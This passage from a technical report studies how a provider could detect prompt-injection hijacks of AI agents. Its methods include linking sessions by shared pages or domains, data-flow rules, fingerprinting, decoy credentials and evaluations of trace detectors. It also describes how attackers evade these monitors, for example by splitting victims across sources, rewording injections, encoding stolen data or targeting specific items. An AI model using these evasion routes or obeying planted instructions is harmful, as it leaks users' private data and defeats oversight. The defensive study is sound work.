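| Forum thread on printer faults | 5 of 12 | 0.01% | 4,200 | 8 in 10^18 |
| Personal blog | 1 of 12 | 0.00001% | 830,000 | 1 in 830,000 |

A coincidence of 1 in 5,000 would be strong evidence if the provider had tested only the news page, but among 50 million items, thousands could reach that level by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. That number has to include every item the provider might have found, even those that none of the 12 sessions contained, so the threshold becomes 1 in a billion. Only the forum thread meets it. The blog has by far the highest ratio, but it rests on one session, and a search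 of 50 million items could turn up dozens like it.

A more common item requires more matches. With 12 hijacked sessions, two matches are enough if one session in a million reads the item, three if one in 10,000 does, and six if one in 100 does.

A match this strong shows that the sessions have something in common, which may not be an attack. For example, all five may belong to one company with a faulty printer. The provider should count customers instead of sessions, and compare the hijacked sessions with ordinary ones that involved similar tasks. Someone then has to read the thread. If it contains planted text, the provider can search the traces of all 1,000 sessions in which an agent read it to see which agents obeyed, whereas a bank has no record of which cards a thief copied.

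### Pooling alerts that are too weak alone

The same method works with unconfirmed alerts. The detector in the earlier example raises 80 true alerts and 10,000 false ones a day, or about one false alert per 1,000 sessions. Suppose agents in 1,000 sessions read a planted page and 25 of them obeyed it. The provider would expect about one false alert among those sessions, but the hijacks would add 20 true ones. The chance of 21 or more alerts when one is expected is below 1 in 10^20.

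A reviewer who opened alerts at random would find one hijack in every 126, but 20 of the 21 alerts linked to this page are hijacks. Twelve alerts would have been enough to pass the 1-in-a-billion threshold, so the detector could have missed more than half of the hijacked sessions and the provider would still have found the page. Pooling alerts by item eases the base-rate problem because false alerts are spread over millions of items, while a campaign's true alerts collect on one.

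Some false alerts also share a single source. A detector that reacts to suspicious wording might flag 300 of the 1,000 sessions that read a security article like those in Google's web scan. The article would then rank above the real attack, but a reviewer could dismiss all 300 alerts after reading it once.

It is uncertain how well the method would work on real alerts. Araujo and colleagues' noisiest test had one falsely marked card for every real victim, whereas the provider's detector raises 125 false alerts for every true one. They also assumed that thieves misused at least 5% of the cards exposed to a leak, but models obeyed injections from the open web in only 0.2% to 8% of trials.

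A single customer could hardly trace hijacked sessions to a shared source. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, a firm with 1,000 sessions a day would have about one hijack every 100 days, and almost never two from the same campaign. The New England bank had a similar difficulty. It had heard nothing from the card networks and had to buy its sample of stolen cards from criminals. Card networks have far more data. Mastercard announced in 2024 that it was scanning billions of cards and millions of merchants to find compromised ones sooner. It also claimed to cut some false positives by "up to 200%", although an ordinary percentage reduction cannot exceed 100%.

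A provider might instead give the pooled records to a language model and ask it to find the attack. Azarafrooz tested this on a small benchmark with two sets of 54 scenarios, using only Anthropic's Claude models. A model that read every incoming message and one that judged each session separately both lost about half their recall when the attacks became visible only across sessions. The log fitted easily into the model's input, so length limits did not cause the drop. A third version, which kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments, held up better, although Azarafrooz's company had designed the benchmark around that idea. Harmless-looking fragments from different sessions can also combine into an injection against the model reading them, a risk that counting items avoids.

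### Shared destinations

Hijacked sessions may also contact the same attacker's server, so the provider can test outside domains the same way it tests pages. In the running example, agents contact 200,000 domains a day, so the corrected threshold is 0.05 / 200,000, or 1 in 4 million. Suppose 25 sessions contact a new domain and all are hijacked. If four of them trigger alerts, the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 80 million, which is below the threshold.

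The detector would need a recall of only 16% here, compared with 44% for the planted page, because most agents that read a planted page ignore it, while few innocent agents visit an attacker's private domain. A content-blind detector could also run this test, which needs domains and times but no text.

Mastercard reports a similar use of shared destinations. In October 2025 it said that during six months of market testing, its data helped partners take down malicious domains that had affected nearly 9,500 online shops. It linked the domains to an estimated $120 million in fraud. Its Mastercard Threat Intelligence product page gives later totals of more than 10,000 merchants and $172 million. These are the company's own estimates for a service it sells, but they suggest that taking down a modest amount of criminal infrastructure can protect many victims.

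Attackers can quickly change where they send stolen data. The *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report* from Recorded Future, a Mastercard subsidiary, found that 94% of the merchant accounts criminals used to test stolen cards in 2025 were new to Recorded Future's records. A list of known bad domains would probably go out of date just as fast, so a provider would have to link hijacked sessions within hours.

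An attacker could register a separate domain for every victim. The provider might then link the domains through their registration dates, server addresses or URL structure. Criminals reuse tools. Recorded Future, for example, attributed 26% of the year's infections with card-skimming code to a single kit. If an attacker uses a popular file-sharing service instead, the domain won't link the hijacked sessions, because millions of innocent sessions also contact it. The provider would have to count sessions by the account or folder that received the data.

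### How often planted text repeats

Sessions can be linked only if attackers reuse something, and on the open web they reuse a lot of text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* grouped its 15,387 injections into 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of the injections. It removed capitals and punctuation, replaced numbers with placeholders, and put texts in the same template if their main words overlapped by more than 75%. A provider that stored text could link sessions this way even when the agents had read different pages. This would help when planted text spreads through a shared supplier, much as a breach of one reservation platform affected more than 160 businesses, according to Recorded Future's report.

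The 95% figure overstates how often separate attackers repeat each other. Four of the ten most widespread templates each appeared on a single host, which had copied the text across its own pages. Another template appeared on 1,018 hosts, but its counts almost exactly match those for an unusual header called X-LLM, which suggests that one operator or piece of software produced most of the copies. Such repetition is still useful for tracing, because the provider wants to find a single source.

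There is much less evidence about data theft, since only 13 of the injections tried to extract data, too few to show whether thieves reuse their texts. The injections also included 144 templates that appeared only once. An attacker could avoid template matching with little effort by using a language model to reword each message.

Malicious pages also tend to stay online for a long time. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* checked older copies in the Internet Archive and found that 66% of the archived pages already contained an injection a year earlier. A provider that confirms a malicious page would therefore have good reason to search many months of old telemetry.

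### When shared behaviour is not innocent

Facade, Google's insider-threat system, instead treats shared behaviour as a sign of innocence. This approach assumes that several people are much harder to compromise than one, an assumption Kantchelian and colleagues compare with rules that require more than one person to authorise an action.

Those rules work because each person decides separately. Agents running on the same model do not, so a text that deceives one may deceive many. The attacker also doesn't have to do extra work for each victim. If 100,000 agents read a planted page and 2% obey it, the attacker hijacks 2,000 sessions. A filter like Facade's could discard all of them, and a larger campaign would make that more likely.

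A provider still needs some way to discard common events, because new websites become popular every day. It could ask whether users chose the destination independently, instead of how many agents went there. Take two invented domains that agents had never contacted before today:

| | Concert ticket site | Attacker's domain |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that contacted it | 5,000 | 25 |
| Users who named the concert or site in their request | 4,600 | 0 |
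| Where agents found the address | Searches, users' messages, many emails | One email text |
| Filter on shared behaviour | Discards | Discards |
| Filter on users' requests | Discards | Keeps |

An attacker could open accounts and have them request the malicious domain, so the provider should count only established customers. The provider could also discard destinations that many customers have used for months without trouble, though an attacker may take over a trusted site.

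This filter would still flag some newsletters as attacks. A shop might email 100,000 people a link to a new survey, and agents told to deal with the morning's mail might open it. As in an attack, no user would have named the site, and every agent would have found the address in the same text. A reviewer could clear the newsletter by reading one copy, so the work would grow with the number of mailings rather than the number of recipients.

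### Where linking fails

Linking sessions doesn't help when an attacker writes an email for one victim and uses a server only once. Attackers with many victims can get some of the same protection by splitting them across several sources. American Banker's *The Dark Art of Buying Back Stolen Card Data* reports that criminal shops often mix cards from several breaches to hide the common point of purchase. If the attacker in the example spread the 25 hijacks over five pages, each with 200 readers, the provider would see about four alerts per page where it expected 0.2. That would happen by chance about 1 time in 18,000, which is far too often to single out a page among 50 million items. If all five pages sent data to one server, the destination test would still find it.

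A malicious site may also show its instructions only to AI agents, or to one visitor in ten, so a reviewer who opens the address later may find nothing. Ordinary pages change too. When researchers reloaded pages in January 2026, about three months after the original crawl, 34% of the injections they had found in page elements were gone, in some cases because a listing had expired. A provider should therefore link sessions by a fingerprint of the text the agent received, and keep a copy of anything suspicious.

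Attacks from very popular pages are hard to detect because those pages' normal traffic also triggers many alerts. Suppose the 25 hijacks came from a comment on a page with 100,000 readers a day. The provider would expect about 100 alerts without the attack and see about 120 with it, an ordinary fluctuation. Banks have the same difficulty. *Common Points of Compromise Detection Using Network Analysis* (Mookiah, Azizsoltani and colleagues, 2020) describes typical filters that keep only merchants with between 100 and 100,000 cards and a fraud rate above 1%. The 1% minimum would also exclude most pages with planted instructions, because so few agents obey them.

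Dividing a busy page's sessions by time can help. Araujo and colleagues treated each payment terminal in each week as a separate place, and a provider could do the same with each page in each hour. If all 25 hijacks fell within one hour, about 4,200 sessions would have read the page in that hour, producing 24 alerts where the provider expected four. The probability of that many alerts by chance is about 3 in 100 billion, which just passes the significance threshold even after correcting for 24 times as many tests.

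Some customers' contracts may forbid the provider from combining their data with other customers' data. The sessions lost this way would probably not be random. If these customers are mostly companies with agents in their staff's mailboxes, the provider could trace planted web pages well and still miss an email campaign aimed at those companies. Losing a random half of the sessions would not matter much in the 1,000-reader example, since the provider would still see about ten alerts where it expected 0.5, which passes the threshold.

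## Data-flow rules and planted decoys

When an attacker sends one email to one victim, the provider has no other sessions to link, and a new account has no history to compare with. Data-flow rules and decoys are older security methods that need neither linked sessions nor account history. A data-flow rule tracks what an agent has read and where it then sends data. A decoy is a fake credential or record that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so someone who uses it has probably stolen it.

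### A rule for risky sequences

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* lists three properties that are dangerous in combination: an agent processes untrustworthy input, has access to private data, and can change things or communicate externally. Meta advises developers to allow at most two of them in any session. An assistant that reads and answers email needs all three, but its provider can still watch for sessions that combine them and also contact a destination the user never named:

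```
named   = destinations identified by the user's request
outside = empty
private = no
risk    = low

for each tool call, in order:
    if the call can carry data to a destination not in named:
        if outside is not empty and private = yes:
            raise risk to at least medium
            if the destination appears in outside:
                raise risk to high
    if the result came from an outside source:
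        add the result to outside
    if the result contains private data:
        private = yes
```

Requests for web pages count as calls that can carry data, as in ShadowLeak. A user can also name a destination indirectly, for example as "my manager", if the provider can find the address in a trusted source such as the company directory. The table applies the rule to the hijacked email summary and two innocent sessions, all invented:

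| | Hijacked email summary | Summary sent to a manager | Replies to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Summarise today's email | Summarise today's email and send it to my manager | Answer everyone who asked for a quote |
| Outside content read | Message 9 | Message 9, which the agent ignores | Customers' emails |
| Private data read | Personnel email | Personnel email | Price list |
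| Source of the destination | Message 9 | Company directory | Customers' emails |
| Risk | High | Low | High |

The rule can't distinguish the replies from the hijacking. It would also flag an agent that accepts an invitation through a link or fills in a supplier's online form. In a mailbox, the first two conditions almost always hold, because a stranger's message is outside content and the messages around it are private. The rule therefore does little more for a mail assistant than check for unnamed destinations.

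Suppose the rule catches 90 of the 100 hijacks in the 10-million-session example but also flags 2% of innocent sessions. It would raise about 200,000 false alerts a day, and a flagged session would have about a 1-in-2,200 chance of being hijacked. That is 45 times the chance for a session picked at random, so the rule would be a useful addition to a learned score, but it would raise too many false alerts to use alone.

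The provider could avoid many newsletter alerts by ignoring links that the agent opens exactly as they appeared in an email, since the agent has added no data to them. The ShadowLeak agent, by contrast, had to insert the employee's details into the address. However, an attacker could get around this rule by supplying many fixed links and learning something from which ones the agent opens.

The rule helps with the misdirected contract, a theft that comparison with other agents could not detect. The user named the supplier, but the attacker's address came from an email, so the rule raises an alert. A supplier that had actually changed its address would trigger the same alert. The rule fails when the user asks the agent to reply to the attacker's message, because the attacker is then a destination the user named.

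### Labels for who may read what

To catch that last case, a provider has to know who may see each piece of data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft system called FIDES that attaches two labels to everything an agent handles. One records whether an untrusted party could have written it, and the other lists its permitted readers. When the agent combines two items, the result is untrusted if either item is, and only people who may read both may read it:

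readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read a contract and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a price list, only Ben and Chloe may read a text based on both. An agent that attached the personnel email to its reply to the attacker would break this rule, even though the user had named the recipient.

Users sometimes want to share data with someone new. *Flowsh* (2026) sets out a rule that allows this, as long as untrusted content cannot have influenced the decision to send. This is hard to prove because nobody can reliably trace which words in a model's input led to which words in its output. Costa and colleagues' basic method therefore treats everything the model writes after reading even one outside email as untrusted.

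They measured the cost on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without rules, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, and with rules none did. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
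| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The rules did not reduce the ordinary agent's performance on travel tasks, because many of the travel tools could run after the agent had read untrusted text, as long as no confidential data leaked. Many banking tasks, by contrast, required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also how an injection works.

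FIDES recovers some of the lost tasks by showing the main model a placeholder instead of the untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text and answers questions about it. This requires rebuilding the agent, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that such methods also slow agents down substantially. A provider that only wants a risk score could calculate the labels from the trace afterwards. The tasks that the rules blocked would then go ahead, but most of them would trigger false alerts.

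Google already uses similar rules in Workspace. Gavish lists URL checks and policies on which tools an agent may use in sequence, all controlled from a central policy engine. Google can change these rules faster than it can retrain a model, so they suit the first hours of a new attack. Gavish does not report how often the rules interrupt legitimate tasks.

### Comparing what leaves with what the agent read

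A data-flow rule can raise an alert without showing that any private data left. To check whether any did, companies use data-loss prevention software, which searches outgoing messages and web traffic for sensitive material. In a common technique called fingerprinting, the software cuts each sensitive document into overlapping runs of, say, five words and stores a hash of each run, a short code calculated from the text. It then cuts outgoing text the same way and counts the matching hashes.

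Take the invented sentence "The new employee Mara Lind lives at 14 Harbour Street in Oslo", which contains eight such runs:

| Outgoing text | Matching runs |
|---|---|
| An exact copy | 8 of 8 |
| The same sentence with "resides" for "lives" | 3 of 8 |
| "Mara Lind's address: 14 Harbour Street, Oslo" | 0 of 8 |
| A Norwegian translation | 0 of 8 |
| The sentence in Base64, a standard encoding | 0 of 8 |

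Language models routinely summarise, translate and encode text, so fingerprints are less effective against agents than against an employee who copies files. Searching for individual values, such as the name and street address, would still work on the summary and probably on the translation. It would fail on the encoded version unless the provider decoded the text first. A provider can try the standard encodings, but an attacker can ask the model for an unusual one.

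A provider that keeps full traces can compare each outgoing call with whatever the agent read in that session, so it doesn't need the library of fingerprints that ordinary data-loss prevention requires in advance. A match doesn't show that anything is wrong, because users often ask agents to send private data.

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, tested text matching on attempts to steal credentials from agents. Exact matching had an F1 score of 0.51 and a false-positive rate of 8%. Approximate matching reached 0.62 and 11%, and matching by meaning reached 0.79 and 9%. In 50 artificial conversations that leaked a secret gradually, exact matching caught none, while a score that accumulated over the conversation caught 90%. A detector that examined the model's internal activity was much less affected by encoding, with an F1 of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of 1.5%.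 Only a company that runs the model can use such a detector, and at 10 million sessions a day it would still produce about 150,000 false alerts daily. Chauhan and Revankar excluded data sent through tool arguments, the route ShadowLeak used.

### Decoys on people's computers

Decoys are useful for detection because an innocent person should never need one, so they should produce very few false positives. Detectors need that low rate because hijacks are rare. Homoliak and colleagues trace one version to 2003, when the security researcher Lance Spitzner suggested catching spies by placing false emails in mailboxes. Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues later built a platform for distributing decoy documents, described in *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*.

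*Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (Ben Salem, 2012) reports two studies of decoy files such as fake tax returns and medical records. In the first, 52 computer science students placed decoys on their own computers and worked normally for about a week. A hidden tag in each decoy triggered an alert whenever a program read, copied or compressed the file. In the second, 40 people played intruders who searched a colleague's computer for information worth stealing.

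| Decoys on the computer | Accidental touches by 13 owners in a week | Average time to catch each of 10 intruders |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 | 6 | 1.2 minutes |
| 30 | 9 | 1.6 minutes |
| 40 | 24 | 1.3 minutes |

Every intruder touched a decoy within ten minutes, and 27 of the 40 intruders did so within two. Ben Salem concluded that 20 decoys gave the best balance. A decoy's location mattered more than its content. Intruders looking for financial information often opened health documents on the desktop, and they never touched nine of the 40 decoys.

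The accidental touches are surprising because the owners had chosen the hiding places and file names themselves. Some probably came from software, such as media players that scanned the music folder for new songs. With 20 decoys, owners averaged about one accidental touch every two weeks. At that rate, the provider would receive about 66,000 false alerts a day from its 1 million accounts.

*Active authentication using file system decoys and user behavior modeling* (Voris, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of 160 people that combined decoys with profiles of each user's behaviour. They report detecting intrusions within 15 minutes with 95% accuracy and at most one false positive per 40 hours of use. Slides from Allure Security Technology, which holds an exclusive licence to the underlying patents, give a detection rate of 68% at a false-positive rate of 1%. One false alarm per working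 week is tolerable on one computer, but a company with 100,000 staff would get 20,000 a day.

### An agent may read a decoy innocently

Ben Salem's alarm went off when someone opened a decoy, which makes sense for an intruder with no right to be on the computer. Ben Salem argues that opening a file proves little about insiders, because they have legitimate access, and that the evidence against them is taking the information out or using it. Agents are like insiders because they also have legitimate access. A user who asks an agent to find every message about passwords has in effect told it to read the decoy, and the agent opens it much as the media player does when it scans a whole folder.

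The alarm should trigger when the agent sends the decoy out or when someone uses it. Suppose a fake email contains a password for a login page that exists only as a trap. The provider can search outgoing calls for the password and watch the page for attempts to log in with it. The second check works even if the agent encoded the password, since the attacker has to decode it before using it. But it detects the theft only afterward, and misses it entirely if the attacker wanted something else from the mailbox and never tries the password.

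Reading several decoys could still count as weak evidence. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026), a mathematical model of insider detection, finds that waiting for repeated contact with decoys can reduce expected losses, unless a delay is much more harmful than a false alarm. Since an agent can leak data in a single call, a provider could wait for several decoy reads before acting, but act on the first attempt to send a decoy out.

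Each decoy should also be unique, so that the provider can tell which account a leaked decoy came from. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a benchmark that puts fake credentials in an agent's files and counts a leak only when one appears in an output channel. Each credential ends in six random letters or digits, which gives about 2.2 billion possible endings. That is enough for a benchmark, but if 1 million accounts had one decoy each, about 230 pairs would share an ending. The benchmark's credentials also begin with "CANARY", a common name for such traps, which a capable model might recognise.

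### Tests with language-model agents

*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) gave agents five fake credentials and three fake tools, one of them named as a tool for sending data to an attacker's server. It also used a list of approved recipients, web addresses and bank accounts. The system caught 117 of the 129 cases in which GPT-4o-mini followed an attacker's instructions. It caught 125 of 125 for GPT-5-mini, but the paper elsewhere reports that no attack on that model succeeded, so it is unclear what counted as a success in that figure.

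The approved list fired most often, with 120 alerts on GPT-4o-mini compared with 15 from the fake tools. The fake credentials never fired in the standard tests because the agents had no files to browse, but they caught attacks aimed specifically at credentials. An attacker who sends data to an approved contact would avoid all three defences.

Rassul and Rashid had no false alarms in 485 innocent runs (97 tasks, each repeated five times). They calculate that the true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.79%, which would mean 79,000 false alerts a day in the 10-million-session example. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) claims 100% precision for fake tools, on the grounds that no innocent request leads to one.

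One experiment gives reason to doubt such claims. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) set small models to attack a simulated records service. In the first runs, the agent ignored decoys placed elsewhere on the service and stole the records with a real key that the service had leaked. Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a fake one, and another model tried to use it in 19 of 20 sessions. In a later run, an innocent agent that already held the correct key found the fake one, used it instead of its own and lost its access. Using a decoy is therefore strong evidence of an attack, but not proof. The attacking models were also told to break in, whereas a hijacked assistant may have a much narrower task.

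Chauhan and Revankar estimate the chance of catching a thief who can't tell decoys from real credentials and takes one at random:

chance of detection = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

Here m is the number of real credentials, k the number of decoys and β the chance of missing a decoy that is sent out. With two real credentials, eight decoys and a β of 1%, the chance of detection is 79%. It falls to almost nothing if the attacker asks for a particular item, as in ShadowLeak. In the paper's tests, searching the model's output for decoys caught 30% of attacks and raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts.

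Even low recall can be useful if false alarms are rare enough. If 100 of a provider's 10 million daily sessions were hijacked, and decoys were sent out in 20 of those and in one innocent session per million, the provider would get 20 true alerts and 10 false ones a day, a precision of 67%. A false alert might come from a user moving a whole mailbox to another service or forwarding a folder to an accountant. The 67% depends on how often live agents send out decoys in innocent sessions, and nobody has published that rate.

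### Who plants the decoys

A company hosting an agent can add a fake tool without touching its customers' data. A fake email in a customer's mailbox is more intrusive because it can appear in searches, backups and audits, and staff may waste time on it. An agent could also include a fake invoice in a summary, and the user might believe it. A fake password for a trap page carries less risk than a fake fact, though Ghifiardi's innocent agent shows that it can still interrupt real work.

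The customer is better placed than the provider to choose decoys that its staff will recognise. One of Ben Salem's students identified a file as the tax return of a "Sylvia" whom the student did not know. A customer's security team could plant decoys and give the provider only their hashes, so that the provider could search for them without holding a list of the originals. Individual users have no such team, so the provider would have to ask their permission and explain what it had added. A customer who discovered a decoy planted without their knowledge could reasonably doubt whether other items in the mailbox were real, though such decoys might work better as traps.

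### Leaks without an attacker

Agents also leak data by accident. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) describes leaks that affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in local settings files that developers had published, and another 1,160 in places such as old file versions and chat transcripts.

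Fingerprints, reader labels and decoys could all catch such leaks, because none of them requires an attacker. The three-part rule would catch them only if the agent had also read outside content. Stopping an accidental leak is worthwhile, but the session isn't hijacked, and a provider that counts it as a hijack will overstate its detector's precision. Suppose reviewers sort 100 alerts as follows:

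| Finding | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Hijacked, and data left | 12 |
| Hijacked, but no data left | 8 |
| Accidental leak | 30 |
| Neither | 50 |

Precision is 20% for hijacks and 42% for leaks, and 50% of the alerts warrant some action. A provider should report precision for hijacks separately and exclude accidental leaks from its recall for hijacks as well. Otherwise, a faulty update to a coding tool could make the detector look better. If the update caused another 30 accidental leaks and the detector caught them all, the share of alerts that warrant action would rise to 62%, while precision for hijacks would fall to 15%.

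## How detectors built for agent traces perform in tests

Data-flow rules and decoys come from older security work, but researchers have also built detectors specifically for agent traces. These detectors' scores look much better than the results from real card payments and real employees. One detector, DriftNet, found 98.5% of the hijacked sessions in its test and flagged 14 of 947 innocent ones. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of such detectors and ran their own tests. Their results give good reason to doubt that such scores would hold in live traffic.

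### Rules mined from normal traces

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) relies on the routines that many agents follow. It learns them from logs of normal sessions, recorded at a gateway between the agent and its tools. It needs the tool calls and their results, but not the agent's prompts or reasoning.

One example in the TraceAegis paper is a clinic assistant that looks up symptom keywords, gets a list of suitable departments from a triage tool and then fetches each department's checklist. TraceAegis first arranges the tools in levels by the order in which the agent uses them. Orthopaedics and psychiatry share a level because the assistant may consult either one first. TraceAegis then splits each trace into short chains, one for each department, and a language model summarises the conditions under which each chain normally occurs, such as knee or arm pain before a referral to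 orthopaedics. A new trace fails the structural check if its tools run in an unfamiliar order. If the order is familiar, a language model compares the trace's details with the learned conditions. A trace fails this second check if, for example, the assistant sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic.

The researchers tested TraceAegis on this assistant and on a purchasing agent. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis found 289 of 300 abnormal clinic traces, with a precision of 96.7%. The reported accuracy implies that the test also contained about 300 normal traces and that TraceAegis flagged ten of them, a false-positive rate of 3.3%. Without the levels, F1 fell from 0.965 to 0.756.

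But many of the abnormal traces were not hijacks. Some came from improper user requests, and others from a tool that recommended the wrong department, so the test does not measure recall for hijacked sessions. In a separate exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 altered sequences. Liu and colleagues do not report how many normal sessions it flagged there, so its precision is unknown. The company's agent also worked through five fixed stages, whereas a general mail assistant has no fixed routine and would normally open web pages after reading emails.

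### A sequence model that labels each step

*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) trains a model on labelled examples of hijacked and benign sessions. It writes each step of a trace as a line of text containing the tool, the agent's stated reasoning, the arguments and the result. A ready-made text encoder turns each line into an embedding of 768 numbers. Four more numbers describe the email and web addresses in the arguments, mainly whether they lie outside the user's known contacts. A small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, then processes the whole sequence.

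DriftNet estimates the probability that a session was hijacked and labels each step as benign, injection point, hijacked or failed injection. In the invented email summary example, a correct output would label reading message 9 as the injection point and the web request as hijacked. A reviewer would then know which message to distrust and which action to investigate.

The training data came from AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic traces that the same two researchers generated with Meta's Llama 3.3 model. It covers email, banking, web, coding and medical agents. The test set contained 1,722 traces whose tasks did not appear in training. The researchers trained a simple baseline on six features, such as the number of outside recipients and suspicious words.

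| Type of trace | Number | DriftNet flags | Baseline flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked | 775 | 763 (98.5%) | 449 (57.9%) |
| Ordinary | 525 | 8 (1.5%) | 47 (9.0%) |
| Injection read but resisted | 218 | 0 | 37 (17.0%) |
| Hard negative | 204 | 6 (2.9%) | 17 (8.3%) |

These counts give DriftNet an F1 of 0.983. Its advantage over the baseline was largest when the agent obeyed the injection for one or two steps and then returned to the user's task. DriftNet caught 98.6% of those hijacks, while the baseline caught 11.1%. When the agent acted on the injection only once, after a delay, DriftNet caught 93.2% and the baseline caught 17.1%. DriftNet also found the exact step where the injection entered in 98.7% of the hijacked traces.

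The hard negatives in *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) are less demanding than they sound. They contain alarming phrases, such as a request to forward a document to an audit address, but the address belongs to the user's own company because the generator was instructed to keep recipients inside the organisation. The test therefore includes almost no cases where a user asks an agent to send files to a new outside address, which is probably the most troublesome hard negative for a provider. *AgentDrift* lists such cases among its planned additions.

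### A language model as judge

AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall security software, needs no training on traces. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and the model checks whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. If the model labels any action as serving such a goal, AlignmentCheck flags the whole session.

The judge receives tool names and arguments but not the results the tools returned. For the email summary, it would have the request, the calls to read messages and the call to open the unfamiliar web address, but not the planted text. It would have to decide whether opening that address helps to summarise the day's email.

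Some evidence suggests that showing the judge everything can make it worse. When building AgentDrift, Pinjari and Saint-Germain had Llama review the finished traces, including the tool results, against a checklist for each category. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, often because their contents looked suspicious. Pinjari and Saint-Germain checked a sample of 1,200 traces by hand, including 200 hard negatives, and concluded that the model was wrong about the hard negatives because every action in those sessions served the user.

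### AUROC and a 2% attack rate

Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples in the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited. In the set with the largest share, a detector that flagged every trace would have had 86% precision. None of the evaluations varied the share of attacks, and six did not test on data from a second source. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed better evaluations.

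Only four of the eleven reported a measure that does not depend on a particular threshold. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. AUROC, called AUC in the insider-threat studies, is the chance that a hijacked session scores higher than an innocent one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

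Suppose two hijacked sessions score 0.9 and 0.4, and three innocent ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The hijacked session scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a hijacked and an innocent session. AUROC is the share of such pairs, so it is 5/6, or 0.83. If the provider had a million copies of each innocent session, AUROC would still be 0.83, but almost every alert would be false at any threshold low enough to catch both hijacked sessions.

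To see how much this matters, Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on AgentDrift and calculated their precision at a prevalence of 2%. The content-blind ones would suit a provider that may not read its customers' data:

- The behaviour model uses ten features, such as the number of calls and the share of calls that send or change something.
- The combined model adds a count of how often the agent used each tool.
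- The sequence model is a small neural network that reads the tool names in order, along with the ten behaviour features.
- The word model is not content-blind. It weights the words and word pairs in the full text of the trace.

The researchers set each trained detector's threshold to catch 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data. They kept AlignmentCheck's own rule for flagging a session and ran it with two underlying models, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

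| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Word model | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0 of 825 | 100% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

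Even with an AUROC of 0.879, the combined model produces mostly false alerts when few sessions are hijacked. If 20 of 1,000 sessions are hijacked, it catches about 15 of them and also flags 188 innocent sessions. That is 12.2 false alerts for every true one, or a precision of 0.076.

The choice of innocent sessions also had a large effect on precision. The combined model flagged 11.8% of ordinary traces and 38.7% of hard negatives, which made up 27% of the test pool. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 0.117 with only ordinary traces as the innocent sessions and 0.039 with only hard negatives. A vendor could triple its reported precision by testing on ordinary traces instead of hard negatives, without changing the detector or the number of attacks. A provider can't choose its mix of innocent sessions, and the mix will differ between a law firm's agents and a household's.

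The pool also left out sessions in which the agent read an injection and resisted it. The combined model flagged 21.8% of those. These sessions count as innocent, so flagging them would add to the false alerts of a provider whose customers receive many failed attacks.

### Unfamiliar tools

AgentDrift contains 103 tools, and in the standard test a detector has seen all of them in training. But a provider's customers keep connecting new ones. Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect of unfamiliar tools by hiding a growing share of the tool names during the test. Tool coverage is their term for the share of calls that use a familiar tool.

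At full coverage, the sequence model ranked sessions best, with an AUROC of 0.936, followed by the combined model at 0.879 and the behaviour model at 0.830. With every tool name hidden, the order reversed. The sequence model fell to 0.674 and the combined model to 0.787, while the behaviour model, which ignores tool names, stayed at 0.830. The rankings crossed between 78% and 48% coverage, so a provider that chose the sequence model for its score at full coverage could have the worst of the three once about half the tools were new.

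False alarms increased even more sharply. The sequence model's false-positive rate rose from 4.5% at full coverage to 73.7% at zero, and the combined model's rose from 19.2% to 65.7%. For a provider with 10 million sessions a day, the sequence model's daily false alerts would grow from 450,000 to more than 7 million.

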